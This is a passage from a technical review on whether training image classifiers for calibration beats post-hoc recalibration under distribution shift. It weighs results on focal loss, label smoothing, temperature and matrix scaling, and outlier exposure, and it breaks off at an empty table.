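The claim that training for calibration beats recalibration under shift comes mainly from experiments that Karandikar and colleagues published in 2021. They compared training objectives that directly reward good calibration with what they call standard practice, cross-entropy training followed by temperature scaling. On corrupted photographs, the calibration objectives as a group gave better uncertainty estimates. A year earlier, *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, by Mukhoti and colleagues, reported a related advantage for focal loss. Networks trained with it were better at telling shifted images from familiar ones, even when the competing networks had temperature scaling.

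### Twelve training objectives on corrupted photographs

Karandikar and colleagues built each objective from a main loss and an added calibration loss. The main loss was cross-entropy, focal loss or mean squared error. The added loss was one of four:

- soft ECE, described earlier;
- maximum mean calibration error (MMCE), another differentiable substitute for ECE;
- accuracy versus uncertainty calibration (AvUC);
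- a soft version of AvUC that they designed themselves.

They tried all 12 pairings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet they used only cross-entropy as the main loss, because it outperformed the other two there.

AvUC rewards a network for being certain when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong. It sorts predictions into four groups, according to whether they are accurate (A) or inaccurate (I), and certain (C) or uncertain (U):

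$$\ell=\log\left(1+\frac{n_{AU}+n_{IC}}{n_{AC}+n_{IU}}\right)$$

Each $n$ is a weighted count of the predictions in that group. In the original version, the weight of a wrong but certain prediction shrinks as its confidence rises. For a two-class mistake, the weight is 0.040 at a confidence of 0.95 and 0.009 at 0.99, so the network can lower the loss by becoming more confident in its mistakes. Karandikar and colleagues suspect that this is why AvUC gave poorly calibrated networks in their tests. Their soft version removes this fault. With its simplest settings, the weight rises from 0.57 to 0.87 between the same two confidences.

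On ordinary test images, soft AvUC lowered ECE the most relative to the variation between runs, followed by MMCE and soft ECE. The best highlighted result was on CIFAR-100, where ECE was 82% lower than with cross-entropy training and accuracy was 0.7% lower in relative terms (about 79.4% instead of 80%, for example).

For shifted images, Karandikar and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C at five severities and averaged ECE over the types of corruption. The calibration objectives as a group did better than standard practice, but the best objective varied and was not always one they had proposed. They left out ensembles, which had the lowest ECE under heavy corruption in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, so the advantage they report applies only among single networks.

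Their ECE also differs from the usual one. It squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root. If 90% of predictions have no gap and the other 10% have a gap of 0.30, the usual ECE is 0.03 and theirs is 0.095. Their figures are therefore not comparable with most others.

### Focal loss on noisy and unrelated images

Mukhoti and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with each of several losses, then measured how well the entropy of the outputs separated ordinary test images from photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and from CIFAR-10 images with the strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C. The table gives the AUROC in per cent. "Brier loss" means training on the Brier score, and the last column is for the version of focal loss they recommend, in which $\gamma$ varies between examples.

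| Shifted images, network | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, temperature scaling | Label smoothing, 0.05 | Brier loss | Focal loss, γ = 3 | Focal loss, variable γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, ResNet-110 | 61.7 | 59.7 | 68.7 | 94.8 | 96.7 | 90.8 |
| House numbers, Wide-ResNet | 96.8 | 97.6 | 84.6 | 94.5 | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| Noisy images, ResNet-110 | 77.5 | 75.2 | 72.2 | 84.1 | 82.3 | 85.1 |
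| Noisy images, Wide-ResNet | 81.1 | 80.7 | 71.1 | 85.0 | 82.2 | 87.1 |

In every row, one of the two versions of focal loss had the highest score, but neither version beat the Brier loss in all of them. Label smoothing did worse than ordinary training in three of the four rows. The choice of network could also matter as much as the loss. With cross-entropy, one network scored 62% on house numbers and the other scored 97%.

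These scores are weak evidence of calibration. A noisy picture of a frog still has a correct label, and a network that recognises the frog should stay confident. If noise left accuracy unchanged, a calibrated network could have an AUROC of about 50%, which would count as failure here. A network that gave every noisy image a confidence of 0.20 but classified 60% of them correctly could score 100% despite a calibration error of 0.40 on those images.

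The test is also a poor way to judge temperature scaling. A single temperature mostly preserves the order of the outputs, and here it changed the score of the cross-entropy networks by at most 2.4 points. It could have greatly improved their calibration on noisy images without affecting the results in this table.

### How strong was the recalibration?

Going from these results to the advice "train for calibration instead of recalibrating" takes several assumptions:

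1. The post-hoc correction in the comparison was about as good as such corrections get.
2. The trained networks win because of their training, and would still be ahead if the ordinary networks and the trained ones had the same recalibration.
3. Artificial corruption resembles the shifts that occur in use.
4. A lower ECE means better probabilities.
5. An engineer can tell beforehand which training objective to use.

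Karandikar and colleagues' own results show that ordinary temperature scaling was not the best correction available. For networks trained with plain cross-entropy, fitting the temperature by minimising soft ECE instead of NLL on the held-out data worked consistently better, particularly under shift. Their abstract credits "calibration-sensitive procedures" with the better results under shift, and these include fitting a temperature this way. Some of the advantage over standard practice is therefore available without retraining. This gain probably comes from a higher temperature, which would help an overconfident network when accuracy falls.

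Their CIFAR-100 figures also suggest that recalibration had unusually little effect. The best ECE was 82% below that of the ordinary network and 70% below that of the ordinary network after recalibration. Recalibration therefore left 0.18/0.30, or 60%, of the original error and removed 40%. In experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues, temperature scaling removed between 77% and 81% of the error on four CIFAR-100 networks. Different networks and a different version of ECE could explain the gap, so it doesn't prove that the baseline was badly fitted. Mukhoti and colleagues did take more care over their baseline. They chose the temperature with the lowest validation ECE after finding that minimising NLL gave a weaker baseline.

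### Recalibrating the trained networks too

On familiar data, the result of the comparison depends on which models are recalibrated. Mukhoti and colleagues report ECE before and after temperature scaling for 11 pairs of dataset and network, including pairs for two text tasks, sorting newsgroup posts by topic and judging whether film reviews are positive. Five of the pairs follow, with the variable version of focal loss.

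| Data, network | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, recalibrated | Focal loss | Focal loss, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.175 | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.044 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.153 | 0.055 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Newsgroup posts, convolutional network | 0.179 | 0.024 | 0.069 | 0.022 |
| Film reviews, Tree-LSTM | 0.074 | 0.026 | 0.092 | 0.018 |

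Cross-entropy with temperature scaling had a lower ECE than raw focal loss in eight of the 11 pairs. When both networks had a fitted temperature, focal loss had the lower ECE in all 11, though sometimes by very little (0.0107 against 0.0109 for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10). Focal loss therefore usually did not replace recalibration, but it did improve the recalibrated result.

Karandikar and colleagues found something similar on ordinary images, where the added calibration losses still lowered ECE substantially after recalibration. Neither result shows what happens under shift. A temperature fitted on unshifted data can undo the lower confidence that protected a network trained for calibration when its accuracy fell. On the film reviews, for instance, the best temperature for the focal-loss network was 0.7, which raises its confidence.

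### Corruptions, averages and the choice of measure

Both papers test shift mostly on small photographs with artificial corruptions. Averaging over corruption types hides some of the variation, since a training objective can do better on average and still do worse on fog or blur. The corruptions also don't include new patients, new scanners or new label frequencies. Roschewitz and colleagues reached the opposite recommendation on eight tasks with natural shifts.

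Karandikar and colleagues also report three alternatives to ECE, but all three estimate calibration error and, like ECE, don't measure refinement. Mukhoti and colleagues report NLL, which also reflects refinement. After temperature scaling, focal loss had a lower NLL than cross-entropy in all nine image pairs. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 it was 0.88 against 1.07, at nearly the same accuracy. The correct class was also among the network's five most probable classes more often (94.4% against 93.8%), which suggests that focal loss improved more than just the top confidence.

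The order was reversed on the two text tasks, where focal loss had lower ECE after recalibration but higher NLL (0.94 against 0.88 on newsgroup posts, and 0.50 against 0.41 on film reviews). The temperatures were chosen to minimise ECE, so fitting them to NLL might have changed some of these gaps. These results are all on familiar data, but there is no reason to expect ECE to be a more complete measure on shifted data.

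No objective won everywhere, so having to choose one is a drawback that the averages don't capture. If all 12 objectives were exactly as good as standard practice, and the 13 results differed only by independent random variation, the best of the 12 would still beat standard practice 12 times out of 13. The finding by Karandikar and colleagues concerns the objectives as a group, so it is much less vulnerable to this problem. But someone who trains one network has to pick one objective, usually without labelled images from the shifted distribution.

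### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer work better supports the claim that a temperature fitted on familiar data is unreliable under shift than the claim that training for calibration works better. Moreo cites Karandikar and colleagues only for the first claim, and then studies post-hoc methods designed for shift. Hekler and colleagues also support the first claim, finding that recalibration can be worse than no correction.

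*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests the point on large pretrained models for satellite images. A temperature fitted on clear images did not usefully reduce ECE under cloud. At the third level of severity, one group of models had an ECE of 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. The result again depended on the measure, as temperature scaling was making ECE worse by the fourth level but still improved NLL at the fifth.

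The evidence for the positive half is weaker. In the digit tests by Dong and colleagues described earlier, the soft ECE loss did about as badly as temperature scaling. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) describes both training-time and post-hoc methods as often fragile under shift, and proposes changing the training further by filtering frequencies in the images.

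How well focal loss calibrates also depends on the network. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) reports that its ECE on a CIFAR-100 task was 0.066 with BiT, a large residual network, and 0.149 with CoAtNet, which combines convolution with attention. Focal loss calibrated worse on that task than the baseline with no calibration method. The comparison is about architectures, not shift, but it is evidence against treating the 2020 results as a general property of the loss.

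One change made in training did help in the satellite experiments. Replacing the models' final layer with a sparse variational Gaussian process, which learns a distribution over functions instead of fixed weights, roughly halved their overconfidence under heavy cloud at comparable accuracy. It also tripled ECE on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108, and was more demanding to train. If ECE under heavy cloud fell from 0.40 to 0.20, say, the new layer would reduce average calibration error once more than about a quarter of the images were heavily clouded. An ordinary network with a deliberately high temperature might offer a similar trade-off for much less work.

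## Whether the advantage remains when both kinds of model are recalibrated

A training method can do badly on raw probabilities and still come first once every network has a post-hoc correction. In *Calibration Bottleneck*, Wang and Zhang (2024) proposed PLP, a training method that freezes a network's layers group by group, starting with those nearest the output. They compared it with nine other training methods on four image datasets, and PLP had the best average rank after they recalibrated every network. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared 13 training methods without recalibration, and PLP came third from last. The experiments differed in other ways too, so recalibration may not fully explain the change in rank.

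A network's raw probabilities matter if they will be used as they are, but someone who will fit a correction anyway needs to know which combination of network and correction is best. Xie and colleagues propose a method that penalises a network for moving away from the predictions it made early in training. It lowered ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.092 to 0.013, and on corrupted CIFAR images it had a lower ECE than most of the other methods. But their main comparisons include no temperature-scaled network, so they don't show whether the method would still help after a correction is fitted.

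In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020), Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues argued that researchers should compare models' negative log-likelihood (NLL) only after setting each model's temperature to its best value, because the ranking can otherwise be arbitrary. In one ImageNet test, averaging an ensemble's predictions over altered copies of each image made its NLL worse without temperature scaling and better with it. They studied only data from the training distribution, where anyone can fit a nearly optimal temperature, which isn't the case under shift.

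### When softer training leaves the pipeline unchanged

Training that only shrinks a network's logits can't improve a pipeline that ends in temperature scaling. Suppose it divides every logit by $c$. If the ordinary network's fitted temperature is $T$, the new network's will be $T/c$, and

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z/c}{T/c}\right)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z}{T}\right).$$

The two pipelines give identical probabilities for every input, familiar or shifted. The table shows this for the blurred-camera example, with a second network whose logits are half as large. Both networks correctly classify 85% of sharp images and 65% of blurred ones.

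| Network | Fitted temperature | Sharp, raw | Blurred, raw | Sharp, recalibrated | Blurred, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Halved logits | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

On blurred images, the ordinary network's raw probabilities are too high by 0.25 and the softer network's by 0.10. After recalibration, both are too high by 0.13, so the softer network has lost its advantage and is worse calibrated than before. Without recalibration, however, it would have been underconfident by 0.04 on sharp images.

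Training for calibration seems to work partly like temperature scaling. *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness* (2024) finds that training on softened labels shrinks the features that the final layer turns into logits, which has much the same effect as dividing the logits by a temperature. The match isn't exact, because the final layer also adds a fixed offset to each class's logit, and shrinking the features doesn't change those offsets.

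When networks differ in architecture, their calibration before recalibration is also a poor predictor of their calibration afterward. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) found almost no rank correlation between ECE before and after temperature scaling across a large collection of CIFAR-10 networks, and similar results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

### Eight natural shifts and 420 networks

Roschewitz and colleagues tested both raw probabilities and complete pipelines on natural shifts. Their eight datasets were:

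| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 | Photographs of animals | Other subtypes of the same classes |
| Entity30 | 30 | Photographs of animals and objects | Other subtypes of the same classes |
| CameLyon | 2 | Tissue slides from three hospitals | Slides from two other hospitals, with different staining |
| CXR | 2 | Chest X-rays from one collection | Another collection, with other scanners and patients and a different share of disease |
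| RETINA | 5 | Retinal scans from one collection | Two collections from other countries |
| EMBED | 4 | Mammograms from one scanner model | Five other scanner models, and another image type from the first |
| iCam | 182 | Wildlife camera photographs | Photographs from other locations |
| DomainNet | 345 | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches |

The researchers trained 420 networks with cross-entropy, focal loss, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, or the last two combined. Of these networks, 240 cover every combination of the five losses, six architectures and eight datasets, and the other 180 started from pretrained models. They tested each loss with ten post-hoc corrections, counting variants with and without outliers separately. They chose fixed strengths for label smoothing and entropy regularisation based on average calibration on in-distribution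 data.

Among the networks trained from scratch, the combined penalties without recalibration gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, their ECE was half that of ordinary training. Neither penalty alone was as consistent. The losses gave similar accuracy when averaged over classes, so the lower Brier scores probably come more from better probabilities than from better classification.

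After recalibration, no training loss consistently beat cross-entropy on either ECE or the Brier score. If the combined penalties had made the networks much better at telling easy shifted images from hard ones, their recalibrated Brier scores should have been better than cross-entropy's. The results fit the halved-logits example better, which suggests that most of the advantage before recalibration came from lower confidence.

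Roschewitz and colleagues ranked every combination of loss and correction by ECE for each of the 48 pairs of architecture and dataset. They used the Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would produce, then the Nemenyi test to compare the combinations two at a time. For nearly all corrections, they found no significant difference between the losses.

The losses may still not be equally good, because the test could easily miss small but real advantages. With 50 combinations and 48 rows, for instance, two combinations would need average ranks about 12 places apart to differ significantly at the usual 5% level. However, the six rows from each dataset share the same images, so they aren't fully independent, and the significant differences are somewhat less certain than the test implies.

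### Outliers mattered more than the loss

Adding unrelated images to the calibration set, known as outlier exposure, made more difference under shift than the choice of training loss. On all eight datasets, corrections with outlier exposure gave the best ECE and Brier score under shift, whichever loss the network was trained with. Roschewitz and colleagues found a significant difference in ECE between corrections with and without outliers, but no significant difference between the correction methods once they accounted for outliers.

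Energy-based calibration was no better than temperature scaling with the same outliers, even though it was designed for shifted data. Temperature scaling with outliers was the most consistent method across datasets. The texture photographs helped even on medical tasks, where they looked nothing like the scans. Another correction, which combines isotonic regression for each class with ensemble temperature scaling, tended to lower accuracy.

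The best number of outliers varied by dataset. Roschewitz and colleagues chose about 10% of the size of the calibration set because, for most corrections and datasets, no other amount gave better calibration on both familiar and shifted images. They based this choice partly on results from the shifted test sets, which gives outlier exposure an advantage over the training penalties, though probably a small one, since they used the same percentage everywhere.

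The cost of outliers on familiar images appeared on Living17, Entity30, RETINA, CameLyon and CXR, and the significance tests confirmed it.

Density-aware calibration, which adjusts the temperature using an image's distance from the training images, was less reliable. It helped substantially on EMBED, worsened calibration under shift for some corrections on CameLyon, and had little effect on Living17, CXR and Entity30.

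The raw probabilities of networks trained with the combined penalties did not differ significantly from those of any pipeline with outlier exposure. An engineer could therefore get similar calibration under shift from either approach, and the penalties need no outliers. But ordinary recalibration, without outliers, brought these networks back to about the level of all the others. This suggests that fitting a temperature on familiar data often undoes part of the penalties' benefit, as it did for the network with halved logits.

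### Pretrained networks and ensembles

The other 180 networks began with the image encoders of DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP or MAE, large models already trained on huge collections of images. For the four medical datasets, Roschewitz and colleagues also used BioMedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and text. After fine-tuning, or further training on the task, these networks were much better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch. The improvement was largest in the Brier score, partly because the pretrained networks also classified more images correctly.

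Size doesn't explain this. Among networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated, and a ViT-Base that started from DINOv2 was better calibrated than the same architecture trained from scratch.

The main findings on losses and corrections also held for the pretrained networks. The combined penalties gave the best raw probabilities under shift on six of the eight datasets, though often with worse calibration on familiar images. Temperature scaling with outliers also led on six datasets when calibration was averaged over familiar and shifted images. Outlier exposure still improved on the raw probabilities, perhaps because the higher temperature limits the sharpening that did harm in Hekler and colleagues' tests.

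Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles, each averaging the predictions of three randomly chosen networks. These were better calibrated under shift than their members, whichever correction was used. Without recalibration, ensembles of networks trained with the combined penalties had substantially better ECE and Brier scores under shift than ordinary ensembles on every dataset. However, their ECE on familiar images was worse for five of the datasets.

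Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while applying it to the averaged predictions gave better calibration on familiar images. This is probably because averaging calibrated networks produces an underconfident ensemble. If two members give "malignant" a probability of 0.85 and the third gives it 0.15, the ensemble's confidence is only 0.62. An ensemble's confidence is never higher than the average confidence of its members, while its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. Because the ensemble is underconfident on familiar images, its accuracy can fall somewhat under shift before it becomes overconfident, but fitting a temperature after averaging removes that margin.

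The same reasoning may explain why outlier exposure stopped helping in ensembles. It often worsened calibration under shift, particularly on RETINA, EMBED and CameLyon, and worsened it more on familiar images. Averaging had already lowered the ensemble's confidence, so a higher temperature could easily push it too low. The best results overall came from ensembles of pretrained networks, with ordinary temperature scaling for each member and no outliers.

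### Are regularised networks harder to recalibrate?

Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) argued in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* that penalising confidence in training not only loses its advantage after recalibration but makes the final pipeline worse. The table gives ECE on familiar test data before and after temperature scaling, for a small convolutional network on the newsgroup posts and a ResNet-32 on the other datasets.

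| Data | Cross-entropy | Recalibrated | Label smoothing | Recalibrated | Focal loss | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.030 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.064 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.195 | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.208 | 0.031 | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

Cross-entropy had the highest ECE in every row before recalibration and the lowest afterwards, though on CIFAR-100 the difference from label smoothing was negligible. A fourth method, which penalizes large logits, had a lower recalibrated ECE than cross-entropy on the newsgroup posts, at 0.027.

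The fitted temperatures for networks trained with label smoothing were between 0.96 and 1.11, so temperature scaling had almost nothing left to correct. Their average confidence was about right, but the CIFAR-10 networks were still overconfident on the images they were least sure about.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to a loss of information about which images are hard. For each training image, they recorded the epoch after which the network always classified it correctly, and treated late learning as a sign of difficulty. With cross-entropy, the largest logits varied widely, and images learned early could be partly distinguished from those learned late. Label smoothing compressed these logits into a narrow range where easy and hard images overlapped. As with the pooled model, temperature scaling cannot separate images that have the same logits.

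The timing fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues used the test labels to choose the best possible temperature after each epoch, then measured the remaining ECE. With label smoothing, it began to rise after about ten epochs on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and it rose earlier and further when the smoothing was stronger. They suggest that a network learns easy images first and then fits the hard ones, while the penalty holds down its confidence on the easy ones, so the two groups end up looking alike.

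They also tried the opposite of focal loss, giving more weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently:

$$\ell=-(1+\hat p_y)^{\gamma}\log\hat p_y$$

This made the raw probabilities more overconfident in most cases, but after temperature scaling it gave a lower ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The pattern wasn't uniform across datasets, since cross-entropy did well on SVHN and mild focal loss did best on the newsgroup posts.

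The comparison is somewhat unfair to the regularised networks. Wang and colleagues chose each penalty's strength to minimise raw ECE on the test data, then kept that strength for the recalibrated comparison. A weaker penalty might have worked better with recalibration. The focal-loss networks were also less accurate, at 59% against 73% on the newsgroup posts. These factors may help explain why Mukhoti and colleagues found the reverse, with focal loss ahead after recalibration in all 11 of their pairs.

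The later experiments by Wang and Zhang give stronger evidence against label smoothing, because they report NLL as well as ECE. Label smoothing had a higher recalibrated ECE and NLL than standard training on all four datasets with both networks, even though it was slightly more accurate every time. If smoothing had discarded information about difficulty, one would expect worse NLL despite better accuracy and a fitted temperature. The result doesn't extend to every train-time method. Focal loss had a lower ECE than standard training on CIFAR-100 and a higher one elsewhere. Wang and Zhang say that MMCE, one of the differentiable calibration losses, significantly harms recalibration, but in their results it lowered recalibrated ECE on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with both networks.

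*A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (2023), which examined networks that predict numbers instead of classes, found that adding regularisation before a post-hoc correction did not significantly improve calibration and tended to worsen negative log-likelihood.

The natural-shift experiments support only part of Wang and colleagues' argument. They confirm that a raw advantage can vanish after recalibration. But if regularised networks were much harder to recalibrate, networks trained with cross-entropy should have been consistently ahead, and Roschewitz and colleagues found no consistent winner. Roschewitz and colleagues used label smoothing of 0.05 throughout, which may have preserved more information than the 0.09 that Wang and colleagues used on CIFAR-100 and the newsgroup posts. The harm may also have been too small to notice, since the recalibrated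 networks in the table above differ by about 0.02 at most, and a large shift often causes errors several times that size. Wang and colleagues left shift to future work.

### What training would have to change

On natural shifts, the advantage of the combined penalties disappeared once both networks received the same recalibration. Engineers who train with these penalties should therefore test whether recalibration helps before adding it, preferably on labelled images from a different source than the training data.

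One could test whether training has improved the separation of easy and hard inputs by adapting a procedure that Ashukha and colleagues used on unshifted data. They fitted the temperature on a random half of the test set, scored the other half, then swapped the halves, and did this for five random splits. On a shifted test set, this would give every network a temperature suited to the shift, so differences in overall logit scale would no longer affect the Brier score or NLL. The procedure requires target labels, so researchers could use it to compare training methods, but engineers usually couldn't use it to correct a deployed model. Roschewitz and colleagues fitted their corrections without target labels, so a badly chosen temperature could have hidden a better separation of inputs.

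Training can also take later recalibration into account. Berta and colleagues suggest ignoring calibration error when deciding when to stop training. After each epoch, they fit a temperature on validation data and record the validation loss with that temperature applied. They then keep the network from the epoch where this loss is lowest and recalibrate it. Across several kinds of data and model, this gave a lower test loss than stopping at the lowest ordinary validation loss.

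Chidambaram and Ge, in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, give another reason not to rely on post-hoc recalibration alone. They note that modified training often outperforms temperature scaling, and identify a specific limit on what temperature scaling can achieve when classes overlap.

Training with PLP can improve a network's results even after recalibration. On CIFAR-100, with one of the two networks Wang and Zhang tested, it lowered recalibrated ECE from 0.026 to 0.009 and recalibrated NLL from 0.99 to 0.86, and raised accuracy from 73.8% to 75.5%. They tested it only on in-distribution images, so it is still unclear how much of the improvement would remain under distribution shift.

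## Different winners on different shifted datasets

Kalampalikis and colleagues reported in October 2026 that matrix scaling was the best of twelve methods on two shifted datasets and the worst on a third, where label smoothing came first. They ran every method on the same kind of network and the same images, so differences between laboratories can't explain why the ranking changed.

They trained a ResNet-101 from scratch on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using five random seeds per method. They tested shift on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, and on SVHN digits rotated by between 10 and 180 degrees, a test they took from Jordahn and Olmos. They averaged the results over the corruptions or rotations. The rotated digits aren't a pure covariate shift, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9 but keeps the label 6.

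The twelve entries were:

- an ordinary network, trained with cross-entropy and left uncorrected;
- label smoothing with a strength of 0.1;
- temperature scaling and matrix scaling of the ordinary network;
- two-stage training, once in its plain form and twice in its variational form, with one or ten random noise samples per image (the figures below are for ten);
- five versions of joint training, in which the part that acts as the calibrator learns more slowly than the rest.

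Kalampalikis and colleagues held back 20% of the training images on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and 5% on CIFAR-100, to choose the best checkpoint of every network and to fit the post-hoc corrections. None of the results combines label smoothing with a post-hoc correction. The tests therefore compare the raw probabilities of a label-smoothed network with the recalibrated probabilities of an ordinary one, and can't show whether smoothing still helps after recalibration.

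For each dataset, they ranked the entries by accuracy, NLL and Brier score and averaged the three ranks. Under shift, matrix scaling had an average rank of 1.7 on SVHN, 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 12.0 on CIFAR-100. Label smoothing had 6.3, 4.0 and 1.0. ECE was not part of the ranking, but it changes just as sharply from one dataset to the next:

| ECE under shift | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
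| Ordinary network | 0.438 | 0.207 | 0.419 |
| Label smoothing | 0.346 | 0.114 | 0.112 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.359 | 0.162 | 0.309 |
| Matrix scaling | 0.239 | 0.076 | 0.654 |
| Two-stage variational training | 0.205 | 0.083 | 0.096 |

Even on ordinary CIFAR-100 images, matrix scaling cut accuracy from 65.0% to 46.4%, probably because it overfitted the calibration set. On the corrupted images, accuracy was only 30%. If the model was overconfident throughout, an ECE of 0.654 means that its average confidence was about 0.96.

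### Which method stands for each family

Label smoothing, a training method, beats temperature scaling, a post-hoc method, in seven of nine comparisons under shift (three datasets, each scored on ECE, NLL and Brier score). Against matrix scaling, another post-hoc method, it wins only three, all on CIFAR-100. Whether training or recalibration appears to hold up better therefore depends on which recalibration method and which datasets are tested.

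Kalampalikis and colleagues write that regularisation-based approaches such as label smoothing are often more robust under shift, which they call consistent with the 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues. That study did not include label smoothing, and in Kalampalikis and colleagues' own experiments a post-hoc correction ranked first on two of the three datasets. Their main table of results under shift gives full results for six methods. Matrix scaling appears there only in a row for the best method on each dataset, so its failure on corrupted CIFAR-100 images appears only in the appendix.

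A better version of matrix scaling might have changed the CIFAR-100 result. In the benchmark by Berta and colleagues, plain matrix scaling barely improved on temperature scaling when there were several classes. Structured matrix scaling, which adds penalties but has the same number of parameters, beat close to 95% of the competing methods on average on image tasks with several classes, including CIFAR-100. Those tests had no shifted images, so it could perform differently on corrupted ones. Still, the collapse of matrix scaling on CIFAR-100 is a failure of one way of fitting the correction, and is only weak evidence about post-hoc methods in general.

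Which approach does better also depends on whether two-stage training counts as a post-hoc method or a training method. Like a post-hoc method, it keeps the feature layers frozen, but it trains new classification layers on the original training images and needs no calibration set. Kalampalikis and colleagues group it with the post-hoc methods, which means a post-hoc method had the lowest ECE under shift on all three datasets. This report counts it as a training method, so training had the lowest ECE on SVHN and CIFAR-100.

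Some of these leads are too small to trust. On CIFAR-100, the ECE of label smoothing had a standard deviation of 0.051 between runs, which is too large to distinguish its result from that of two-stage variational training. Matrix scaling and two-stage variational training can't be distinguished on CIFAR-10 either. The large gaps, such as 0.112 against 0.309 on CIFAR-100, are far bigger than the variation between runs.

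### The choice of measure

The table below gives NLL and Brier score under shift, with a last row for a model that gives every class the same probability.

| Method | SVHN, NLL | SVHN, Brier | CIFAR-10, NLL | CIFAR-10, Brier | CIFAR-100, NLL | CIFAR-100, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 2.19 | 0.86 | 1.03 | 0.42 | 2.54 | 0.71 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.05 | 0.85 | 1.19 | 0.41 | 3.32 | 0.81 |
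| Matrix scaling | 2.14 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 29.62 | 1.33 |
| Two-stage variational training | 2.06 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 2.66 | 0.77 |
| Equal probabilities | 2.30 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

Label smoothing has a lower NLL than temperature scaling on all three datasets, but its Brier score is clearly better only on CIFAR-100. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, temperature scaling's Brier score is lower by 0.01, which is no larger than the variation between runs. Label smoothing makes extreme confidence rarer, which affects NLL more than Brier score.

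On CIFAR-10, the label-smoothed and temperature-scaled networks also had nearly the same accuracy under shift (74.2% and 74.3%). Label smoothing had a lower ECE (0.114 against 0.162) but no advantage in Brier score, so its probabilities were probably worse in some way that ECE doesn't measure. They may have separated right predictions from wrong ones less well, or been less accurate for the classes the network didn't predict.

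Smoothing doesn't always help NLL, either. Kalampalikis and colleagues also trained networks on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, to predict 40 yes-or-no attributes. On unshifted images, label smoothing worsened the NLL from the ordinary network's 0.23 to 0.35, while temperature scaling had an NLL of 0.24. Both methods had a Brier score of 0.15.

Even the top-ranked method on SVHN can give badly calibrated probabilities. The row for equal probabilities gives each digit a probability of 10% regardless of the image, and it has a better NLL on the rotated digits than the temperature-scaled network. Only five of the twelve entries beat this trivial answer on NLL, and matrix scaling, which ranked first, beat it by just 0.16.

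Two-stage variational training shows why a low ECE isn't enough. It had the lowest ECE under shift on SVHN and CIFAR-100 and the second lowest on CIFAR-10, but it recognised fewer images:

| Accuracy | SVHN | SVHN, rotated | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.8% | 47.0% | 90.5% | 74.3% | 65.0% | 45.9% |
| Two-stage variational training | 94.7% | 41.7% | 90.3% | 73.9% | 52.7% | 38.4% |

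Label smoothing reached 47.1% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, almost nine points higher than two-stage variational training. It also had a better NLL and Brier score, though its ECE was slightly higher. A clinic that sends low-confidence scans to a doctor would have more scans to check by hand if its model were well-calibrated but less accurate.

The loss of accuracy may not be typical of two-stage variational training. In Jordahn and Olmos's original 2024 experiments, a Wide ResNet trained this way had an accuracy of 71.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary network. In the 2026 tests, the method's accuracy varied much less between runs than the ordinary network's, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points against 1.33. This could be because all five runs shared one first-stage network, as the runs did in 2024. If so, part of the loss could come from a single weak network.

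The average rank gives accuracy a lot of weight, because accuracy is one of the three ranked metrics and also affects the other two, NLL and Brier score. Averaging the ranks is a reasonable way to choose a model to use, but not to determine which method keeps its probabilities calibrated.

### The same correction, fitted during or after training

Kalampalikis and colleagues came close to a direct test of whether calibration works better during or after training by fitting three kinds of calibrator both ways. The table gives each calibrator's ECE under shift, first when fitted after training and then when trained jointly.

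| Calibrator | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
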